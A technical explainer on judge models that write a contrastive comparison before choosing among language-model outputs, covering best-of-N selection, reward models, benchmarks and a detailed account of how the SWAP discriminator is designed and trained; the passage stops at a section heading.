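# Judge models that write a comparison before choosing among language-model outputs

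## Ways of choosing among a language model's outputs

A judge model is a language model that picks one of several outputs that another model, the generator, has produced for the same input. These outputs, called candidates, can be full answers, plans or single next steps in a longer solution. Papers on search systems usually call the judge a discriminator. Some judges return only their choice, while others first write out how the candidates differ. Since at least 2021, researchers have tested whether the written comparison makes the choice more accurate.

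A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so ten runs on the same question can give ten different answers. On a hard question, a few may be right and most wrong. A system can easily sample more answers, but it still needs a way, such as a judge, to choose which one to return.

### Whole answers and single steps

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, drew 32 answers to each of 512 school arithmetic problems from a small model with one billion parameters. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, but at least one of the 32 was right on 77.2% of the problems. This second figure, called the coverage, is what a perfect chooser would score. If every answer were right with the same independent probability s, the coverage of n answers would be 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which here is over 99%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More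 Sampling Hurts*, prove that this textbook formula is only an upper bound, because some problems are much harder than others and the model fails them repeatedly.

The two standard ways to choose one answer from many are best-of-N and the majority vote. Best-of-N samples N answers and returns the one the judge prefers. A majority vote, also known as self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer and needs no judge. In Hou's experiment, majority voting scored 45.5%, well above a single sample and well below the coverage. The vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and Bay and Yearick show that extra samples then make the wrong answer more likely to win. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model and reward-weighted voting all levelled off before 100 samples, while coverage kept rising. Voting also requires final answers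 that match exactly, so it is of little use for essays.

A judge can do better than the vote, but only if it is quite reliable. Hou took a perfect checker and reversed its verdicts at random. With 10% of verdicts wrong, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 53.1%, and with 30% wrong it fell to 28.7%. The drop is steep because even a low error rate can let through more wrong answers than right ones. If 2 of the 32 answers to a problem are right, a checker that errs on 10% of its verdicts passes, on average, 1.8 of the right answers and 3 of the 30 wrong ones, so a random pick among the passed answers is right less than 40% of the time.

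Tree search applies the same idea to the steps within a solution. The generator proposes several next steps, the discriminator picks one or a few, the system adds them to the partial solution, and the cycle repeats until an answer appears. One example is SWAP, whose discriminator compares candidate steps in writing. Errors compound if one bad step spoils a solution. A discriminator that is right 90% of the time at each of eight steps would then get all eight right only 43% of the time. A step is also harder to check than an answer, since there may be no answer key for it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that more sampling can make a useful step increasingly likely to appear without making it easier to recognise, and that a checker of finished answers does not necessarily help in choosing between steps.

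### Four kinds of chooser

In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), someone asks what Schrödinger's cat illustrates, and there are three answers to choose from. The first correctly names quantum superposition, the state in which the cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The second is identical except that it names quantum entanglement, which concerns linked particles and is wrong here. The third repeats the wrong answer and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

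A **scalar reward model** gives each answer a single number and no text. The one Liu and colleagues tried gave 4.48 to the correct answer, 4.47 to its wrong twin and 4.66 to the longer wrong answer, so best-of-3 would have returned the longer wrong answer. Developers usually build such a model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a number, then training it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r is the score. By this formula, the correct answer had a 50.2% chance of beating its twin and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer answer.

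A **process reward model** also outputs numbers, but one for each step of an answer, so it can locate a mistake without explaining it. If the second answer were written as three steps (the atom may or may not have decayed; so the cat is alive and dead at once; this is entanglement), a good process reward model would score the first two steps high and the last one low.

A judge that gives a **direct verdict** reads a question with two answers, labelled A and B, and outputs a letter. An **explain-first judge** reads the same text but writes an explanation before choosing. For example, if A says Schrödinger's cat illustrates superposition and B says it illustrates entanglement, the judge might write that the cat is a single system in two states, that entanglement requires linked particles, and that A is therefore right. The order matters because each token a language model produces depends on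 the text before it, so the explanation can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

The explanation in this example is contrastive, meaning that it describes how A and B differ. A critique of B alone could praise its clarity without mentioning the one word that matters. However, a judge that gets the physics wrong can write an equally fluent comparison in favour of B.

### One candidate at a time, two together, or many

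Judging is pointwise when the judge sees one candidate at a time, pairwise when it sees two and listwise when it sees many. The choice affects accuracy and the number of calls. Judging 16 candidates takes 16 pointwise calls, or 120 pairwise calls if every pair is compared. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), which tested judges on reranking full answers and on step-level search, found pairwise judging promising in some domains and single ratings much worse. Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which pointwise scores never do. Listwise judging needs only one call, but the judge has to consider every candidate at once.

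When judges see two candidates in the same prompt, they tend to favour one because of where it appears. Swapping the order and asking again reveals this position bias. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found that the swap changed 38.6% of one small model's verdicts and 7.7–12.9% of those of the strongest models of the same kind. Careful researchers therefore run every pair in both orders, which doubles the cost.

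### How researchers measure a chooser

The easiest test to run uses labelled pairs. Lambert and colleagues' benchmark has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A chooser scores a point when it ranks the chosen answer higher, so random guessing scores about 50%. Some of the chat pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, and a chooser can do well on these by recognising the strong model's style.

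Liu and colleagues closed much of that loophole. They had GPT-4o write most of both the right and wrong answers, put subtle errors in the wrong ones, and produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, scored 46.6% on these comparisons, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

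*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can identify correct answers to difficult questions. Each of its 350 pairs contains a right and a wrong GPT-4o answer to the same exam, logic, maths or coding question. Judges see every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore scores 0%, and one that picks at random each time scores about 25%. Tan and colleagues use a random baseline of 50%, so the several trained judges they place below it may be inconsistent rather than worse than guessing. Scalar reward models avoid this penalty because they give each answer the same score in either order.

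In 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench's pairs when giving a direct verdict. By November 2026, Subramanian had measured 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, 93.1% with reasoning, and 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Subramanian averaged over the two orders of each pair, which is more lenient, but that accounts for only part of the rise. The best judges now score so high that JudgeBench leaves little room to distinguish them.

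Final-answer accuracy after selection measures how often the judge picks a correct answer from N samples, which is closer to real use. The result depends on the generator as much as on the judge, so Hou reports the share of the possible gain that selection achieves, (accuracy after selection − accuracy of one sample) / (coverage − accuracy of one sample). The checker with 10% of its verdicts reversed achieved 57% of the possible gain, and by the same formula the majority vote achieved 44%.

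At least for reward models, accuracy on labelled examples predicts fairly well how accurate the selected answers will be. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mostly used prompts with one right answer among four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. They also had 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers on seven other tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and the accuracy of the selected answers was 0.87.

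### Two early systems

Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, had a model write a comparison before choosing between two given answers. They took the idea from philosophy and psychology, where a contrastive explanation answers "Why P rather than Q?" In one of their examples, someone has a bag of peanuts and raisins and wants the sweeter snack. The useful explanation is that peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet, and the size and colour of raisins are irrelevant.

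The team collected sentence patterns that people used in such explanations, like "P are … while Q are …", and an explainer model filled in the blanks for the two answers. A second model, GPT2-XL, then computed how probable each answer was given the question and each explanation, and the method chose the answer with the higher total. The table gives percent accuracy, without any training on the task, on Winogrande (resolving an ambiguous reference) and PIQA (choosing the more workable way to do a physical task).

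| Text added to the question | Winogrande | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Free-form text | 54.9 | 63.9 |
| Clarifying questions with answers | 55.1 | 69.5 |
| Contrastive explanations by BART-Large (0.7 billion parameters) | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| Contrastive explanations by T5-11B (11 billion) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| The T5-11B explanations with the contrast reversed | 57.6 | 69.5 |

Contrastive explanations worked better than the other kinds of text. After training on the tasks, their gain over using the question alone shrank to 1.7 points on Winogrande and 3.8 on PIQA.

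The last row comes from a test of whether the answering model used the contrast. Paranjape and colleagues swapped the two answers inside each explanation, so that raisins became salty and peanuts sweet. Accuracy fell, which they took as evidence that the contrast mattered. But about half of the gain over using no explanation remained on Winogrande, and nearly two thirds remained on PIQA, so part of the benefit probably came from having relevant words in the prompt, regardless of which answer they favoured. The test is imprecise, since human raters thought the reversed text favoured the other answer in only 67% and 59% of cases, respectively. Raters also found just 43% of the sampled Winogrande explanations factually correct, although the sample came from questions on which the explanations had corrected a wrong answer.

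Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *GRACE*, used a discriminator with about 340 million parameters to score each candidate next step in a maths or logic problem. The discriminator writes no text and outputs only a number, D. The system keeps the step with the highest value of (1 − β) · log p + β · D, where p is the generator's own probability for the step and β sets the discriminator's weight. For training data, they sampled solutions that ended in a wrong answer, aligned each with a reference solution, and found the first wrong step. They then paired that step with a right step that followed the same correct beginning, and trained the discriminator to score the right step above the wrong one by a margin.

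On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a fine-tuned FLAN-T5 model scored 26.9% when it took its most probable continuation, 33.3% with a majority vote over 40 samples and 34.3% with GRACE. Using a verifier that scored only complete solutions gave 20.5%, which was worse than no selection. With LLaMA-7B, majority voting scored 20.7% and GRACE alone scored 16.2%, but voting over solutions that GRACE had guided scored 30.9%.

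### Three changes that need separate controls

A new judge model that explains before choosing often differs from the older method it is tested against in two other ways: it compares candidates instead of scoring each one separately, and it has learned from a stronger model. Any of these three differences could produce its gain over the older method.

Comparison during training can help even if the finished chooser scores candidates one by one. When Khalifa and colleagues trained their discriminator to label single steps as correct or incorrect, accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems was 16.8%. Training on pairs of steps raised it to 38.2%, though the discriminator still scored each step alone when used. To isolate the effect of comparing at the moment of choice, a study has to give one model the same candidates both side by side and one at a time, and let it write the same amount in each case.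 Subramanian came close to this with 14 models that write no text. Pointwise checklists significantly helped several of the weaker models but hardly ever the five strongest. However, a checklist also splits the judgment into as many as twelve yes-or-no questions, some written by another model, so the conditions differed in more than whether the candidates were compared.

Measuring the effect of explaining requires testing the same judge on the same pairs with the same instructions, with and without text before the verdict. Tan and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 50.9% to 56.6% by replacing a direct prompt with one that has the judge analyse both answers. However, the new prompt also has the judge solve the problem itself first, which may explain the gain. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner design, keeping the prompt fixed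 and switching the reasoning mode of Qwen 3 models on and off. But the text this mode produces before the verdict is general reasoning, which doesn't necessarily compare the candidates.

A judge trained on explanations written by a stronger model, the teacher, learns about the right answers as well as the habit of explaining. The results of Paranjape and colleagues show how much the choice of explainer can matter even without such training. Their best explainer was seven times the size of the model that chose the answers. BART-Large, which was smaller than the choosing model, produced most of the gain on PIQA but little more than a third of it on Winogrande. For a trained judge, the matching control is an otherwise identical judge trained on the teacher's verdicts without the explanations. Another option is bootstrapping, in which the judge's own base model writes the training explanations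 and the researchers keep only those that end in the known right choice.

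## How the SWAP discriminator compares candidate steps and how it is trained

SWAP, a system that searches for solutions to maths, logic and coding problems, has one of the clearest complete designs for an explain-first discriminator. Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2025) presented it at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning*. They had posted a preprint in October 2024 (Xiong, Payani and colleagues, 2024), and parts of the design changed between drafts.

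SWAP's discriminator compares candidates, explains its choice and learns from a stronger model, GPT-4o. Separating the effects of these three changes would require a control for each. With SWAP, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 92.6% on GSM8K, up from 76.9%, but that gain comes from the whole search system, not just the discriminator.

### How SWAP searches

SWAP uses two trained models, a generator and a discriminator. The generator serves as the policy, which proposes what to do next; the world model, which works out the result; and the controller, which decides whether the solution is finished. The discriminator chooses among candidates.

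One sample problem asks how much profit Josh makes if he buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise the house's value by 150%. The policy's first action is to add up what he spent, and the world model writes the next state, a total investment of $130,000. The world model also updates an entailment graph, which links each new statement to the earlier ones it follows from. Here it links the $130,000 to the purchase price and the repair bill. Three more actions give an increase of $120,000, a new value of $200,000 and a profit of $70,000.

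SWAP's search begins with the world model extracting a goal and a starting state from the question. The policy samples several plans, the world model simulates each plan to its end, and the discriminator keeps the best few. At each later step, the policy samples several actions for every surviving partial solution, the world model simulates the result of each, and the discriminator again keeps the best few. The world model then predicts the result of each surviving action again, this time sampling several versions of the next state, and the discriminator picks one. Once enough solutions have reached an answer, or the search has hit its step limit, the discriminator picks the final answer.

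The discriminator chooses among plans, actions, predicted states and finished solutions. In the experiments, SWAP generated up to three candidates at a time and kept up to three. In a typical step, the discriminator could rank nine actions (three for each of three partial solutions) and then make three separate choices, each among three predicted states.

Comparing candidates is only worthwhile if they differ in substance. When the policy samples a second or third candidate for the same step, SWAP lowers the probability of tokens that would merely rephrase an earlier candidate. For each possible token it computes

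P_ori − γ · P_sem,

sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. P_ori is the policy's usual probability for the token, and P_sem is the token's probability in a paraphrase of the earlier candidates. Suppose three possible first words have usual probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and paraphrase probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. With γ = 0.7, the differences are 0.11, 0.23 and −0.04. The second word now has a probability of 68%, so the new candidate will probably start differently from the old one. γ begins at 0.7 and shrinks by 5% with each token, which lets the candidate start in a new direction and still finish sensibly.

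### What the discriminator reads and writes

For a choice between actions, Xiong and colleagues define the discriminator by this formula:

E, aₜᵇᵉˢᵗ ~ P_d( E, aₜᵇᵉˢᵗ | K_meta, G, H, sₜ, 𝒢ₜ, {aₜʲ, sₜ₊₁ʲ, 𝒢ₜ₊₁ʲ} for j = 1, …, K )

P_d is the discriminator, and ~ means that it samples its output from a probability distribution. The output, to the left of the vertical bar, is an explanation E of how the candidates differ, followed by the best action aₜᵇᵉˢᵗ. The input, to the right, consists of K_meta, a set of notes on common errors; the goal G; the plan H; the current state sₜ in words; the entailment graph 𝒢ₜ for that state; and the K candidates in braces. Candidate j consists of an action aₜʲ and the state sₜ₊₁ʲ and graph 𝒢ₜ₊₁ʲ that the world model predicts will result from it.

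A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole output splits into two factors. With X for all of the input, it equals

P_d(E | X) · P_d(aₜᵇᵉˢᵗ | X, E).

In the second factor, the choice depends on the explanation as well as the input, which makes this an explain-first judge. A judge that gives a direct verdict would have only P_d(aₜᵇᵉˢᵗ | X). The prompt that produces the training data also requires a detailed comparison before a conclusion that names a single option.

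Xiong and colleagues chose this design over a process reward model for two reasons. They argue that a single number oversimplifies a decision with many aspects, and that the numbers a model assigns to separate candidates may not be comparable without careful calibration. Both are reasons to compare candidates side by side, but only the first is much of a reason to write an explanation, since a judge could also read two candidates together and give a verdict without one.

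The input changes a little with the kind of choice:

| Choice between | Context, besides the notes | What comes with each candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans | Goal, starting state and graph | State and graph at the end of a simulated solution |
| Actions | Goal, plan, current state and graph | Simulated next state and graph |
| Predicted states | Current state and graph, chosen action | The candidate is itself a state with its graph |

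Under the formula, the discriminator doesn't need the goal or the plan to choose between predicted states. That makes sense if it only has to judge whether a state follows from the previous state and the action. However, the prompts that Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4o still include the goal and the plan.

GPT-4o wrote the notes in K_meta, one for each training question. Its instructions were to leave out any specific plan for solving the problem and to give general knowledge that helps verify answers and spot errors. For a question about multiplying polynomials, the note contains advice to distribute every term, combine only like terms and watch the signs. To find notes for a new question, SWAP uses a second model that turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then adds to the prompt the notes for the five training questions whose vectors point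 in the most similar direction. Xiong and colleagues also tried compressing the five notes into a shorter text, which made the system faster but slightly less accurate.

### A comparison that finds an error

The prompts contain worked demonstrations of what a comparison should look like. One of them starts from the polynomials p(x) = 2x + 3 and q(x) = x² − x + 4 and asks for the coefficient of x² in their product. An earlier step has already expanded the product correctly:

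2x³ − 2x² + 8x + 3x² − 3x + 12

The next action is to combine like terms, and the world model has predicted two results:

- Option 1: 2x³ + (2x² − 2x²) + 8x + 3x² + (−3x) + 12 = 2x³ + 3x² + 5x + 12
- Option 2: 2x³ + (−2x² + 3x²) + (8x − 3x) + 12 = 2x³ + x² + 5x + 12

The model comparison begins with what the options share (both combine like terms) and then turns to their different results. It traces the difference back to the expanded product, which has −2x² where Option 1 has 2x² − 2x², or zero. Option 1 has therefore lost a term and Option 2 has used the right one, so the conclusion is Option 2. The correct coefficient is 1, and Option 1 would have led to an answer of 3.

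Contrastive explanation works well here. Option 1 looks tidy and its arithmetic is consistent, so a judge that read it alone would have to check every term against the previous line. The results of Options 1 and 2 differ only in the x² term, so a judge that compares them can focus on that term.

Even this demonstration has a small mistake. According to the comparison, the two options give different coefficients for both x² and x, but both results contain 5x. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft of the prompt, which had a third option ending in 8x. Because the mistake doesn't affect the choice, checking the choice would never reveal it.

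### How far ahead to simulate

The discriminator compares plans using the world model's simulation of each plan through to the end, because the text of a plan is often too vague to judge. For actions, it uses only the next state. When Xiong and colleagues gave it more future states for each action, accuracy fell. They examined the errors and concluded that the extra steps had introduced new mistakes, so a good action could be rejected because of an error the world model made several steps later. Actions also need less simulation because an action only has to fit a plan that the discriminator has already selected.

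The same risk applies to plans. Another demonstration asks for a value of k in the equation 2x² + kx + 3 = 0. One plan is to use the fact that the discriminant (b² − 4ac) must be a perfect square, write an equation for k and solve it. The other is to set up the discriminant and solve for k under the same condition. These are the same plan in different words, so the comparison describes both as valid. The choice depends entirely on the simulations, one of which ends in k = 4 or −4 and the other in k = 7.

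SWAP doesn't keep the simulated solution after choosing a plan. It returns to the starting state and samples new actions, so the winning plan has no particular advantage over a nearly identical one that lost. In a case like this, the written comparison reflects one run of the world model. If the simulated results had been reversed, an equally reasonable comparison would have favoured the other plan. The method should work better when the plans differ in substance, and the paraphrase penalty is partly meant to encourage such differences.

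### From comparisons to a ranking

In the published version, the discriminator compares two candidates at a time. An earlier draft also used groups of three. SWAP often has more than two candidates, so it ranks them by giving each a point for every comparison it wins, then keeps those with the most points.

With three candidates, if A beats both B and C, and B beats C, then A has two points, B has one and C has none. If instead A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each candidate has one point and all three tie. A cycle like this can happen because the discriminator writes a new explanation for every pair, and the deciding reason can differ from pair to pair. It might choose A over B because B has an arithmetic error, B over C because C misses a case, and C over A because C's reasoning is easier to follow.

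The tie doesn't matter if SWAP is keeping three plans, because all three go through. But if it needs one predicted state or one final answer, it can't choose by points and has to pick at random or by some arbitrary rule.

Suppose SWAP compares three candidates, A, B and C, and only A is correct. The discriminator prefers A in 90% of its comparisons and chooses between B and C at random. If the errors are independent, A wins both of its comparisons 81% of the time, and the results form a cycle, with each candidate winning once, 9% of the time. If SWAP breaks these ties at random, it selects A 84% of the time. This is lower than the 90% accuracy on single pairs because A has to beat two other candidates, and it would fall further with more candidates.

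Comparing every pair among nine actions would take 36 comparisons. SWAP compares only a random sample of groups, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of candidates. This makes the ranking noisier. If each of nine candidates took part in only two comparisons, a mediocre candidate compared with the two worst would earn two points, as many as the best candidate could.

SWAP also shuffles the candidates before each comparison to protect against position bias. While generating the training data, Xiong and colleagues had noticed that GPT-4o tended to pick the first option when all the options were similar. Shuffling turns this bias into random noise, though it doesn't make any single verdict fairer. A discriminator that always picked the first of two options would still do so, but each candidate would come first about half the time. An earlier draft described a more thorough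 method, in which SWAP rephrased and reordered the options, repeated the comparison and took a majority vote. This can also remove some of the noise, but it requires more calls.

A symbolic check of the entailment graphs removes invalid candidates before the discriminator compares the rest. The graph format makes some faults easy for a program to catch, such as a statement that cites a source missing from the graph. The polynomial error is harder to catch because both options record the new statement as a consequence of the same earlier one. Their graphs have the same structure and differ in the algebra inside the statements, so this kind of error is left to the discriminator.

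SymPlanner, a later system described in *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (2025), gives the symbolic part a bigger role. An external environment eliminates invalid decisions and guides the model towards valid ones, and contrastive ranking then compares the candidate plans jointly.

### Finding wrong steps for the training data

To train the discriminator, Xiong and colleagues needed pairs of options, one known to be right and the other wrong. The training questions come with correct answers but no judgments of individual steps in SWAP's format, so the team had to locate the wrong steps automatically.

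An earlier draft of the SWAP paper describes using several models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3, to write solutions to the training questions. Solutions with a correct final answer count as positive and the rest as negative. The procedure starts from a positive solution, picks a step at random and generates K alternative continuations from that point. A symbolic check discards the invalid ones.

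When a remaining continuation ends in a wrong answer, the procedure compares its steps with the corresponding steps of the positive solution to find where it first goes wrong. It compares meaning rather than wording, so "125a is a three-digit number" and "100 ≤ 125a ≤ 999" count as the same step.

A step can differ from the positive solution and still be right, since many problems can be solved in more than one way. SWAP therefore has a model complete the solution three times from the suspected step, and labels the step as wrong if none of the completions reaches the correct answer. Khalifa and colleagues also looked for the first wrong step by aligning a failed solution with a good one, but SWAP's extra completions make it less likely that a valid alternative step is labeled as wrong.

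Three completions are still rather weak evidence. If a step is sound but the rest of the problem is so hard that only 30% of completions succeed, all three will fail 34% of the time (0.7³), and a suspected step will be wrongly labeled as an error. With a success rate of 50%, this happens 12.5% of the time. The labels are therefore likely to be least reliable on the hardest questions.

The opposite mistake occurs when a wrong step doesn't affect the answer. For example, the third option in the earlier draft of the polynomial prompt drops the term −3x and arrives at 2x³ + x² + 8x + 12. The polynomial is wrong, but the question asks only for the coefficient of x², which is still 1. Completions from this step would mostly reach the correct answer, so the procedure would not label it as wrong. The written comparison in the prompt correctly rejects the step because of the missing term, which shows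 that an explanation can identify errors that the training labels miss.

### Adding GPT-4o's explanations

Each training example pairs one correct option with one incorrect option from the same question. GPT-4o reads the pair, along with the relevant notes and the worked demonstration, and writes a comparison and a conclusion. Xiong and colleagues keep the response only if it selects the correct option.

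An earlier draft of the SWAP paper handled failures differently. When GPT-4o couldn't find the correct option, it was given the answer to help it write the comparison. This keeps difficult pairs in the training data that a strict filter would remove. However, a model given the verdict can write an argument for it without finding the error.

A related weakness is that the filter checks only the choice, not the reasons for it. With two options, a guess is right half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4o finds the real error in 70% of pairs and guesses in the other 30%. The filter would keep all of the explanations from the first group and half of those from the second, so about 18% of the surviving explanations (15 out of 85) would come from lucky guesses. The discriminator would learn from these as if they were sound. The problem is worst on hard pairs, where guessing is most common.

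This process produced about 48,000 pairs for GSM8K, or more than six for each of its 7,473 training questions, and 100,200 for MATH, a set of harder competition problems. To keep the discriminator from learning GPT-4o's preference for the first option, the team varied the position of the correct option before GPT-4o wrote its comparison, and again afterwards by swapping the options and adjusting the text to match. They also varied how the options were described.

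### The stages of training

The discriminator starts as an ordinary instruction-following model, either Llama 3 with eight billion parameters or Mistral with seven billion. In the first stage it learns by imitation. Given the input X, training makes GPT-4o's comparison and conclusion more probable, which amounts to reducing

−log P_d(E | X) − log P_d(aₜᵇᵉˢᵗ | X, E).

The first term covers the explanation and the second covers the choice. In the polynomial demonstration, the explanation is dozens of words long and the choice is two ("Option 2"). If every token counts equally, most of the training teaches the discriminator to write like GPT-4o, and only a small part teaches it to choose. A judge trained on choices alone would be trained only to choose, but from far fewer tokens.

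Training begins with the easiest questions and adds one difficulty level at a time. MATH has official difficulty levels, and for datasets without them, solution length serves as a substitute.

In the next stage, Xiong and colleagues run the complete system on the training questions and collect its errors. They train the discriminator further on these errors, leave the generator unchanged, and repeat the cycle until the results stop improving. This extra training covers mistakes that SWAP's own generator tends to make, which may be missing from other models' solutions. It also focuses on cases where the existing discriminator missed a mistake.

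The last stage is preference training with labels from GPT-4o. It uses direct preference optimisation, which takes a preferred and a rejected output for the same input and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. This gives the model examples of what to avoid, which imitation does not.

By this point, GPT-4o has supplied the notes, the explanations and the preference labels. Training a second discriminator on the same pairs without the explanations could separate the effect of explaining from that of GPT-4o's knowledge. The data would allow this because each pair's label is determined from an answer key and the three completions before GPT-4o writes a comparison. For a fair comparison, the second discriminator would need the same notes and matching later stages.

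### Right choice, incomplete reasons

The demonstrations about 2x² + kx + 3 = 0 show how an incomplete explanation can pass the filter. The problem states that the equation has integer solutions and that its discriminant must therefore be a perfect square. The solver is then asked to find the value of k, as if there were only one.

The discriminant is k² − 24. Setting it equal to n² and rearranging gives (k − n)(k + n) = 24. The two factors differ by 2n, an even number, so they are either both even or both odd. Two odd numbers can't multiply to 24, which leaves 2 × 12, 4 × 6 and their negatives. Taking n as positive, there are four cases:

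| k − n | k + n | k | The equation in factored form | Its solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | (2x + 1)(x + 3) = 0 | −1/2 and −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | (2x + 3)(x + 1) = 0 | −3/2 and −1 |
| −6 | −4 | −5 | (2x − 3)(x − 1) = 0 | 3/2 and 1 |
| −12 | −2 | −7 | (2x − 1)(x − 3) = 0 | 1/2 and 3 |

k can be 7, 5, −5 or −7, and each value gives one integer solution and one fraction. If "integer solutions" means both must be integers, no value of k works, because the two solutions always multiply to 3/2. Either way, 7 is not the only answer.

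In the demonstration for choosing a plan, the winning simulation lists eight factor pairs, including 4 and 6, but solves only the pair 2 and 12, gets k = 7 and stops. The comparison rejects the other simulation because k = 4 and k = −4 are wrong. That reason is valid, since 16 − 24 is negative. The comparison then calls the winner correct without mentioning the unsolved pairs, although the notes in the same prompt recommend considering all potential factor pairs.

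The demonstration for choosing an action is stranger. The winner again gives only k = 7, while the loser gives 5, 7 and 12. According to the comparison, the loser is wrong because factors of 1 and 24 give k = 12.5, not 12. This is a real error, and finding it requires checking the arithmetic. But the loser also includes a valid value, 5, that the winner lacks. It reached 5 by luck, from factors of 3 and 8, which actually give 5.5. The comparison lists all three of the loser's values but doesn't mention that 5 is valid or that the arithmetic behind it is faulty.

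Both choices are defensible, since the winner contains no false value of k and the loser does. However, these demonstrations serve as GPT-4o's examples of good comparisons, and it may learn from them that it can stop after finding a fault in one option. The filter would not remove a comparison for stopping early, because it checks only which option won.

Comparison can also miss errors that both candidates share. In the plan demonstration, both simulations leave out k = 5, so a contrastive explanation need not mention the omission. Critiquing the winner alone, with the question "are there any other values?", would have had a better chance of catching it.

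If the answer key lists only 7, a solution that finds all four values counts as negative. The procedure could then pair a step from that solution with a step from the incomplete solution and label the better step as wrong. The filter would keep GPT-4o's comparison only if it favored the worse step.

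## Other ways to obtain explanations for training a judge

GPT-4o wrote the comparisons that trained SWAP's discriminator, and Xiong and colleagues kept those that picked the right option. Other groups also start with many pairs of answers and a label for the better one in each pair, but no explanations. Labels are much easier to collect, because most people can pick the better of two answers faster than they can write down good reasons. A group can have the judge itself or a stronger model write the explanations, with or without showing it the label.

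### One pair through four methods

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example simple enough to use with each method. A rectangular prism has a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base area of 16 square decimetres, and the task is to find its height. Answer 1 puts the numbers into the formula V = S × h and gets 6. Answer 2 divides 96 by 16 and gets 5. The label marks Answer 1 as better. The explanations that follow are invented for illustration.

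Filtering means asking a model to compare the answers without showing it the label, then keeping the explanations that end in the right choice. In one attempt, the model might point out that 96 / 16 is 6 and choose Answer 1. In another, it might praise Answer 1 for stating its formula, never check the division, and also choose Answer 1. In a third, it might choose Answer 2 because that answer is shorter. The filter drops only the third attempt, and the judge learns to imitate the other two.

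Researchers can also reveal the label by telling the model which answer is better, then ask it to explain why. With the label in the prompt, nearly every attempt ends in the right choice. They delete the label before training, so the judge learns to write the explanation as if it had worked out the answer itself.

Preference training also uses the failed explanations. The judge writes its own explanations, and training raises the probability of the one that found the division error relative to the one that praised Answer 2 for being short.

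A judge can also be trained in two stages. It first learns to imitate a stronger model's explanations of why one answer in a pair is right. It then writes its own explanations for other pairs, and reinforcement learning gives it a reward of +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. The reward does not depend on the quality of the explanation.

### What changes when the writer sees the label

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the combination of filtering and revealing for ordinary question answering. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it explain and answer thousands of training questions. They kept the explanations that reached the right answer, trained the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next round of explanations.

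This loop stalls because questions that the model keeps getting wrong never enter the training data. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer and asked it to explain why it was right, a step they call rationalisation. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 60.0% when trained to answer directly, 68.8% with filtering alone and 72.5% with rationalisation added. Rationalisation raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%. On the GSM8K maths problems, it supplied explanations for only another 0.5% of the questions, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

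The two kinds of explanation come from different distributions. Let x be the question with its two answers, r an explanation and y the right choice. Filtering keeps an explanation with a frequency proportional to

p(r | x) · p(y | x, r),

which is the probability that the model writes r without help, times the probability that r then leads it to y. An explanation that the model would never write unaided can't get through. A model that has seen the label draws from a different distribution, q(r | x, y), without this restriction. That is why revealing helps with hard pairs, and also why it is risky. If a judge trains on many sentences like "Answer 2 contains a calculation error", written by a model that already knew Answer 2 had lost, it may learn to allege errors without looking for them.

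In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. Imitating filtered explanations left accuracy on held-out pairs at 67.4%, against 67.8% for the untrained model. Imitating explanations from a model that had seen the label worked about as well as their best judge, which scored 73.9%. But on RewardBench, which covers different prompts, the judge trained on those explanations did worse than the untrained model. The same happened when they trained on UltraInteract, a set of maths, code and logic problems.

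Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations written with the label revealed were too different from what the judge would write itself. The judge could reproduce them on familiar prompts but wrote something different on new ones. STaR's results don't contradict this, since its main gains from rationalisation were on held-out questions from the dataset it trained on.

### Training on the failures as well

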